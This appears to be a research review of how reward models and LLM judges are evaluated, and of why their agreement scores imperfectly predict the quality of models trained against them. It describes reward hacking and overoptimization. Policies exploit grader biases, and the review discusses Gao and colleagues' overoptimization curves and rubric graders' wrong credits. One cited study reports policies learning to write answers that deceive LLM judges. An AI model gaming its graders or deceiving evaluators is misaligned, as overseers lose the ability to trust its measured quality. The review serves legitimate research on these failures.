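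The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations depends on the task. On 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the reference variance. The correlations were closer together, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%.

Landesberg's results cover a fixed judge that makes one selection. The study trained no model and took the reference labels as given, so errors in those labels count as errors by the judge. The four answers came from different models or instructions, whereas best-of-n usually draws repeatedly from one model. In a pilot that sampled from one model this way, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was just 2.2%, but the pilot had only 24 prompts.

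### Asking for a direct choice

If a judge gives two answers the same score when it grades them separately, a developer can show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On 3,662 pairs that were tied in the separate scores but not in the reference, the judge nearly always made a choice and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

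These recovery figures describe a best-of-2 choice, which is easier than best-of-4, and 500 of the pairs contained a normal answer and a deliberately bad one. The improvement also did not carry over to a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. When comparisons replaced separate scores, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts. Both samples are small, and the jump in GPT-5's recovery with separate scores from 21.0% to 79.8% suggests that the absolute figures depend heavily on the prompts and reference labels.

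Fewer ties don't guarantee more information, because a grader forced to choose between two equally good answers picks one at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models that gave competing answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The same models still picked winners when asked to choose, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, their choice often flipped.

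### A perfect ranking that barely trains

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores.

Consider a policy that writes a good answer and a bad answer to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that sets its probability. The average push on a logit in training is

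probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

For the good answer, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025 under the second. With the same small step size, training the policy with the second takes 1,000 times as many steps to reach any given share of good answers.

Reward variance limits how fast a policy can improve. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. When it is low, the answers the policy is likely to write all earn about the same reward, so changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, and the training objective is almost flat. The objective could still become steep after a little training, so Razin and colleagues also had to show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient.

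Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the truth. They trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of answers, some from the policy and some from a public data set. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's scores 1,000-fold on half of the training prompts, which doesn't change how the answers to any prompt are ranked.

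After normalization to a common scale, the sixth reward model had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.111. The imperfect models ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, but their variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. Even training directly on ArmoRM, with a variance of 0.256, lagged behind one of the imperfect models for the first couple of epochs (each epoch was half a pass over the training prompts). Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because true quality under an imperfect model levelled off sooner and could fall.

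The perfect ranker is an artificial case, since shrinking its scores nearly stops training on half the prompts. Including it also lowers the correlation between accuracy and true gain. Across the six reward models, the true gain after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In another set-up, where all the reward models except the artificial one had similar variances, the correlation between variance and true gain was only 0.26. Reward variance seems to be informative mainly when the reward models differ widely in it.

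### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The variance of a reward model's scores depends on which answers the policy writes, as well as on the reward model itself. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to one excellent answer and 0 to everything else. If a policy writes that answer half the time, the variance is 0.25. If it writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.0001, and training gets almost no signal.

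The proof by Razin and colleagues uses two reward models of this kind, each rewarding a different excellent answer. Each is better for training policies that already write its rewarded answer fairly often, but training can be arbitrarily slow for policies that almost never do. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't show this difference.

The researchers then trained several small policies with four public reward models. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench and the true gain for three of the policies, as scored by ArmoRM on a common scale.

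| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model came first for each policy, though the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to separate. The reward model with the highest benchmark score came first for only one policy. Some of the differences depend on the training algorithm, since with GRPO all four reward models did about equally well on Llama-3.2-1B.

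One response is to make the accuracy measure depend on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes not penalizing a wrong ranking if the answers wrongly placed on top score below the policy's average, because training will not reinforce them. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, this adjusted accuracy usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

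### Too little signal and the wrong signal

A grader is weak when it provides too little usable signal. Best-of-n selection then gets closer to random choice, and training stalls. The developer wastes computing power and misses an improvement, but the policy doesn't necessarily get worse.

Even a correct grader can provide less training signal as training succeeds. *PAPO* (2026) describes using GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on pass/fail rewards. A group of answers provides no signal if they all pass or all fail. The share of such groups rose from about 40% to 69% during training, as accuracy levelled off.

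A grader is dangerous when its scores clearly separate answers by something other than quality, as happens with systematic errors. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies in the table, and each policy gained the most in the grader's own score when trained against it. The true gain was the lowest of the four reward models for two policies and second lowest for the third. High variance speeds up training in whatever direction the grader rewards, so a developer who selected for variance alone would have picked this reward model for all three policies.

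The training algorithm can make a weak grader harmful. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. This solves the problem of small gaps, but it gives a difference of 0.001, which may be noise or a slight bias, the same weight as a difference of 0.2.

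Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an illusory advantage and blame it for failures in training image generators. One reward model scored similar images almost identically, but dark ones slightly higher. Its scores kept rising during training while the images grew unnaturally dark. Training with another reward model produced oversaturated colours. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping the enlarged advantages would only slow this down, because the policy would still be optimizing for the same bias.

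Their remedy is to replace the scores with win rates from direct comparisons within each group, which spreads out the rewards and, in their experiments, reduced the drift. But in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers surface features that LLM judges tend to favour. This flipped about 35% of verdicts when the judge compared two answers directly, against 9% when it scored them separately. Switching to direct comparison can therefore break ties that made a judge weak while also making its biases easier for a policy to exploit.

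## How well does agreement predict the trained model in experiments?

Choosing a grader by its agreement score makes sense only if graders with higher scores also produce better models. To test this, researchers measure several graders' agreement on a fixed set of answers, use each grader to select answers or train a policy, and compare the agreement scores with the results. They report correlations ranging from below zero to 0.87.

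### Selection and training with the same graders

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same Llama model. They reversed a different share of the preference labels for each, so the reward models differed by known amounts. They then treated each one in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect graders, which gave them 90 pairs. Agreement was pairwise accuracy on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, and the outcome was

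share of gain kept = (J_grader − J_start) / (J_true − J_start)

where each J is an average score from the true standard. J_start is the score of the original policy, J_grader its score after optimization against the imperfect grader, and J_true its score after optimization against the standard itself with the same settings. A value of 1 means the imperfect grader did as well as the real standard.

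Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which Wen and colleagues ran without a penalty for drift. They call the relationship weak. Graders with similar accuracy did lead to quite different policies, though "weak" seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75.

The set-up probably favours accuracy as a predictor. Random label reversals produce noise, which usually harms training less than a consistent bias does. The true standard also shares its base model and most of its training data with the graders. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent observations.

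*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more graders. Most questions in the benchmark ask a reward model to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got too many of the 16 right, which left little room for one reward model to beat another.

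They then trained the same policy with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. The benchmark scores of these nine ranged from 50 to 69, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

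Malik and colleagues published the result of every run, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations for different subsets.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on reversed preferences | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that matched the policy | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

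The three reward models in the second row were deliberately bad, and leaving them out changes the sign of the PPO correlation. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but among the usable ones, higher scores were associated with worse policies after training. The −0.26 in the last row means little because those nine policies performed so similarly.

The PPO results may also look better than those a developer would get, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) from each set of runs. A policy that improved and then got worse would still score well.

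### Reward models that don't match the policy

Five mismatched reward models explain the negative correlation. Malik and colleagues built three of them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two came from Tulu, but their preference data contained different kinds of prompts than PPO used.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, between 69 and 73, and the best results in best-of-16 selection. But with PPO they produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point. The two reward models with mismatched prompts did somewhat better, at 57.0 and 58.5. Changing the strength of the drift penalty did not close the gap. The older RewardBench and two other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

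Tulu and Llama Instruct were both fine-tuned from the same Llama base model, so a difference in fine-tuning was enough to cause the problem. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, although they did not show that this explains the poor training results. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's ordinary answers, and their weakness appeared only when training began to change those answers.

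Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers copy the training recipe of the top reward model on a leaderboard and apply it to a base model that matches the policy, rather than simply downloading that reward model.

### Human votes on the trained models

Both studies measured outcomes automatically, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the answers with nine popular reward models. For each prompt, they paired each reward model's top-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a randomly chosen answer, as the rejected one. They then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without using the reward model to score new answers.

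Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and the scores derived from these votes. Of the measures they computed on human preference data, pairwise accuracy was the best predictor. A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing chatbots barely predicted the scores, even though ranking is a natural test for a grader meant to compare finished models. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

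Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same project, lists each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts. Those accuracies correlate with the votes at 0.71, but the correlation drops to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models, which came first and second. Four of the benchmark's authors also helped develop Athene.

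Two reward models on the list also had almost the same accuracy on hard prompts, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3% and the much smaller Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 59.1%. The model trained with OffsetBias scored 1200 on the voters' scale, and the one trained with Nemotron scored 1172, slightly below the original model's 1178. A 28-point gap means voters would prefer the OffsetBias model about 54% of the time. The gap is modest, but the best and worst of the nine trained models were only 44 points apart.

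Frick and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to algorithms such as PPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score and has more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Choosing the answers in the accuracy test

Wen and colleagues found that testing graders on the policy's own answers did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor of results. The correlation with PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy on answers from Vicuna, an older open model, predicted best-of-n results better than accuracy on the policy's own answers did, but it predicted PPO results worse.

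The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The best predictor of best-of-n results was the grader's accuracy on pairs containing a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, it was accuracy on pairs containing a very good answer and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards better answers, so the grader's mistakes on high-quality answers matter more.

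Measuring accuracy on the same kind of prompts as the final test improved predictions for best-of-n but not for PPO. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy on mathematics prompts and mathematics results was only 0.15. What the policy learns from one kind of prompt may affect its answers to others. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67, but the gain largely disappeared when Wen and colleagues held annotation cost constant.

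Frick and colleagues got better predictions by using each reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompt instead of its average accuracy, which raised the correlation with human votes to 0.80. They argue that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area, which an average may hide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built around the preferences of individual users, also reports a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

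Another approach is to check why a grader prefers an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because that reply contains a bulleted list. An accuracy test counts this verdict as correct, although a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points and ignore the user's distress.

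Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a copy of the same eight-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward models' reasoning had already differed before the policy training. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasoning that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

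Across the reward models in the comparison, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average score, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts that were correct and whose reasons also matched a reference explanation had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison seems to include only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large effect on the result. Among the six with individually published averages, which exclude RRM-32B, accuracy has a correlation of 0.65 to 0.81 with the policy's score. Developers would most want to predict a collapse like the one RRM-32B caused, but a single case can't show how often accuracy fails to predict one. The measure that checks reasons also depends heavily on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them.

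### Changing how a judge gives its verdict

Reward models differ in many ways besides accuracy, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, avoided some of this problem by keeping the same judge and changing only the format of its verdicts. They used two LLM judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, to check answers to medical and science questions against rubrics. They then used the verdicts as rewards to train two small policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, with GRPO. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained policies on two test sets per subject, which gave 16 comparisons between any two formats. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

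Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 on each rubric line gave a better policy than asking for true or false in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Accuracy did not explain the improvement:

| Judge | Settings where ratings were more accurate | Comparisons where ratings gave a better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

Ratings made the small judge more accurate in most settings but usually produced worse policies. They made the larger judge less accurate every time but nearly always produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues say ties are a likely reason. In all eight settings, ratings reduced the share of answer pairs with equal rewards, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

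But partial credit does not always help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the researchers trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model, half credit for following either one could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both sometimes taught it both.

Other changes to the format affected accuracy and training in the same direction. The format in which the judge gave its verdict before its critique was the most accurate of three in five of eight settings, and it produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a mistaken critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Checking every rubric line in a single call, which takes less compute, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave a better policy in only six of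 16 comparisons.

The differences between policies were small. In 11 of the 16 comparisons between ratings and true/false verdicts, the one-standard-deviation error bars overlap. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would still win at least ten of the 16 about 23% of the time. The result for the larger judge is harder to attribute to chance, but each trained policy counts twice, once for each test set. It is also unclear whether the pattern would hold for much larger policies.

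### The case that accuracy protects

Some researchers hold that accurate reward models are harder to game. A perfectly accurate grader has no errors to exploit, so it seems reasonable to expect that a grader with fewer errors gives a policy fewer to exploit.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well four reward models for image generators predicted human preferences between images. CLIP and HPS, which they call weak, were right 60% and 73% of the time, while ICT and HP, which they call strong, were right about 88% of the time. They report that their experiments confirmed weak reward models are susceptible to gaming. Their training method therefore drops a weak reward model at the first visible sign of trouble and continues with the strong ones.

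In one experiment, an image generator was trained against CLIP alone. After 400 steps, its CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, but its scores from HPS and HP, which estimate human preference, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Its ICT score had risen by 6.2%, despite ICT's high accuracy. ICT and CLIP both measure how well an image matches its prompt, so the images may have become more faithful to the prompt and less attractive. A developer who relied on ICT as an independent check would have missed the decline in HPS and HP.

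Four reward models are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of their other differences. Ba's earlier work also produced ICT and one of the two data sets used to measure accuracy.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides some support from language models. Policies trained with a seven-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers, whereas a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer length much more stable and gave better results. RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. The researchers concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to gaming mattered more. Larger reward models may be more accurate and also harder to game, without the first causing the second.

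Malik and colleagues provide clearer evidence that accuracy matters. They deliberately trained three bad reward models, the worst of which reduced the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0. They conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

If an LLM judge also measures the outcome, an accurate grader can appear to have trained a good policy when it has trained one that is good at misleading judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Judges without reasoning easily led to gaming. Reasoning judges, which generally do better on fixed benchmarks, produced policies that scored well with the stronger judge that had supplied the labels for training the smaller judges. But these policies scored well by learning to write answers that deceived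 LLM judges, including those behind a popular public benchmark.

### Why the correlations disagree

The reported correlations come from studies that differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Graders | Optimizer | Measure of the result | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven automatic tests | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
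| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight automatic tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | RLOO, a relative of GRPO | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A narrow range of accuracies can hide a real relationship. If a grader's accuracy and its training result follow a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within a narrower group is

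r_narrow = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of accuracies in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group. With r = 0.80 and u = 0.25, the narrow group's correlation is only 0.32. The accuracies in the comparison by Lai and colleagues ran from about 73% to 76% on one benchmark, so a low correlation there says little about how a grader at 60% would compare with one at 90%. But a developer choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard faces the same narrow range, and in that situation the low correlation is the relevant one.

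*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used reward models deliberately chosen to have a wide range of scores on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, so a narrow range can't easily explain its finding. It also measured accuracy on the training prompts, against the same reward model used to measure the trained policy. It found similar trends with other prompts, with a different reward model as the standard, and with a GPT model as the judge of the result.

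The studies' results may be more consistent than the table suggests, because the samples are small. With 13 graders, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes the value Wen and colleagues found for PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests four policies, which adds some information, but it uses the same 13 reward models to train all four.

A less convincing explanation is that other models wrote the test answers. Wen and colleagues got little benefit from using the policy's own answers, and the Llama-based reward models were accurate on the policy's ordinary answers but still gave poor results in training.

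Optimization pressure probably accounts for part of the difference. Best-of-16 selection moves a policy by a KL divergence of only log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, while PPO without a penalty has no such limit. Two studies used the same graders for both methods, so they are more informative than comparisons between studies. In both, accuracy predicted the results of selection better than the results of training. The correlation fell from 0.75 for selection to 0.61 for training in Wen and colleagues' study, and from 0.66 to −0.72 for the 14 usable reward models that Malik and colleagues tested.

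Pressure may not explain the whole drop, because training also depends on how far apart the grader's scores are. Measuring the grader's score and true quality at several points during training would help show whether a disappointing policy had learned too slowly or had exploited the grader's errors.

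## What happens to a grader's scores while a model is trained against it?

While a model trains against an imperfect grader, its score from that grader usually keeps rising. The true quality of its answers tends to rise at first, then level off or fall. To track this, researchers need to measure true quality at many points in training, and human ratings cost too much to collect that often. They therefore usually replace human raters with a stronger grader, which they call the gold grader.

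### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. When they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from the large reward model rose and then fell.

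Let K be the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting one, and let d = √K. These curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the rise turns into a decline. Both depend on the grader and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas for their fit to the data rather than deriving them from a theory.

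The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the start, when the grader picks the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

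Bell-shaped noise alone can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size, so the reward models differed mainly in how far a policy could be optimized against them before its quality fell.

One of their results supports judging reward models by agreement scores. Reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons led to similar gold scores at best-of-1,000, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more data. The researchers call this weak evidence. Their reward models also shared an architecture, a source of labels and a type of training answer, so apart from accuracy they differed less from one another than the reward models on a public leaderboard do.

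A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same K. Adding a penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given K. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher K than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so K is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods.

Developers can delay the decline by collecting fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. Going from four rounds to eight therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows the problem, but with smaller gains each time.

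### What later work changed

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Runs with a loose limit on drift often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. A model trained this way implies a reward for every answer, so they could also measure how accurately it ranked pairs. Within each model size, that accuracy had no discernible relationship with the quality of the model's summaries.

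Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve:

maximum gain = σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization helps only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √log M, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from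 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show whether the rule holds when a policy is trained.

Agreement does determine how the curve begins. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that for light optimization

gain in human-rated quality ≈ A × √K + B × K

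where A is √2 times the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings, times the spread of those ratings. B is the curvature. It depends mainly on whether items with extreme scores, high or low, are better than average, so two graders with the same correlation can have different values of B. On human-rated summaries, translations and stories, forecasts that used both coefficients were more accurate than forecasts from A alone. Choi and colleagues tested these forecasts only up to K = 0.10, whereas picking the better of two answers already gives a K of 0.19. Correlation therefore determines the initial slope, and even the second coefficient covers only a small part of the range that training explores.

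*Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces the later decline to errors among the highest-scoring answers. In its analysis, a grader that is inaccurate there can seem acceptable at a small K, but the policy's win rate collapses as K grows. A grader that ranks good answers accurately can guide training well even if it ranks the worst ones in reverse order.

### One model trained with two graders

These curves show total scores, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a grader's individual decisions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same.

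Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a panel that checked the answers but never supplied rewards. Before training, the researchers compared each grader with the panel's majority vote on the original model's answers. During training, they tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 held-out prompts and calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

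A criterion is newly credited if the grader accepts it now but did not 25 steps earlier. If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel judges reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A fifth criterion that only two judges reject would not count, which makes the measure conservative.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
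|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of what the weak medical grader newly rewarded. This share changed almost identically for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

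A rate of 39% at the start is consistent with 83% agreement because the agreement score also counts every criterion that the grader correctly refused to credit. The original model satisfied only about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight. The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%, so it would have credited about 33%. Nearly a third of those credits would have been wrong before any training.

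The rising rate of wrong credits doesn't prove that the policy was getting better at exploiting errors, because wrong credits make up a larger share of what the grader newly accepts once a policy stops making real progress. But the policy's quality did stop improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the grader's own score kept rising.

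The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but their published scores imply 19%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. In this comparison, the grader with the higher agreement score was also the better one to train against, and even the weak grader left the policy well above its starting score. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

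The panel is also an imperfect standard. The researchers compared its members and both graders with medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76 in medicine and 75 in science. On this test GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, matched the experts as well as the panel members did, and the gap between the two graders was smaller than their agreement with the panel suggests.

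### Errors that training multiplies

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three types, using a language model to describe and classify them:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, the grader accepted a list of items when the criterion required an explanation of each one.
- In 35%, the grader treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, such as the reason for a recommendation.
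- In 29%, the grader matched too loosely. It accepted a related concept, or an answer on the right topic that did not make the required claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training. The policy could cause more of the errors the grader was already making, so it did not need to find an unusual weakness.

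Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also developed a measure that needs no outside grader, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric and when it can't:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

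The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The weak grader's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

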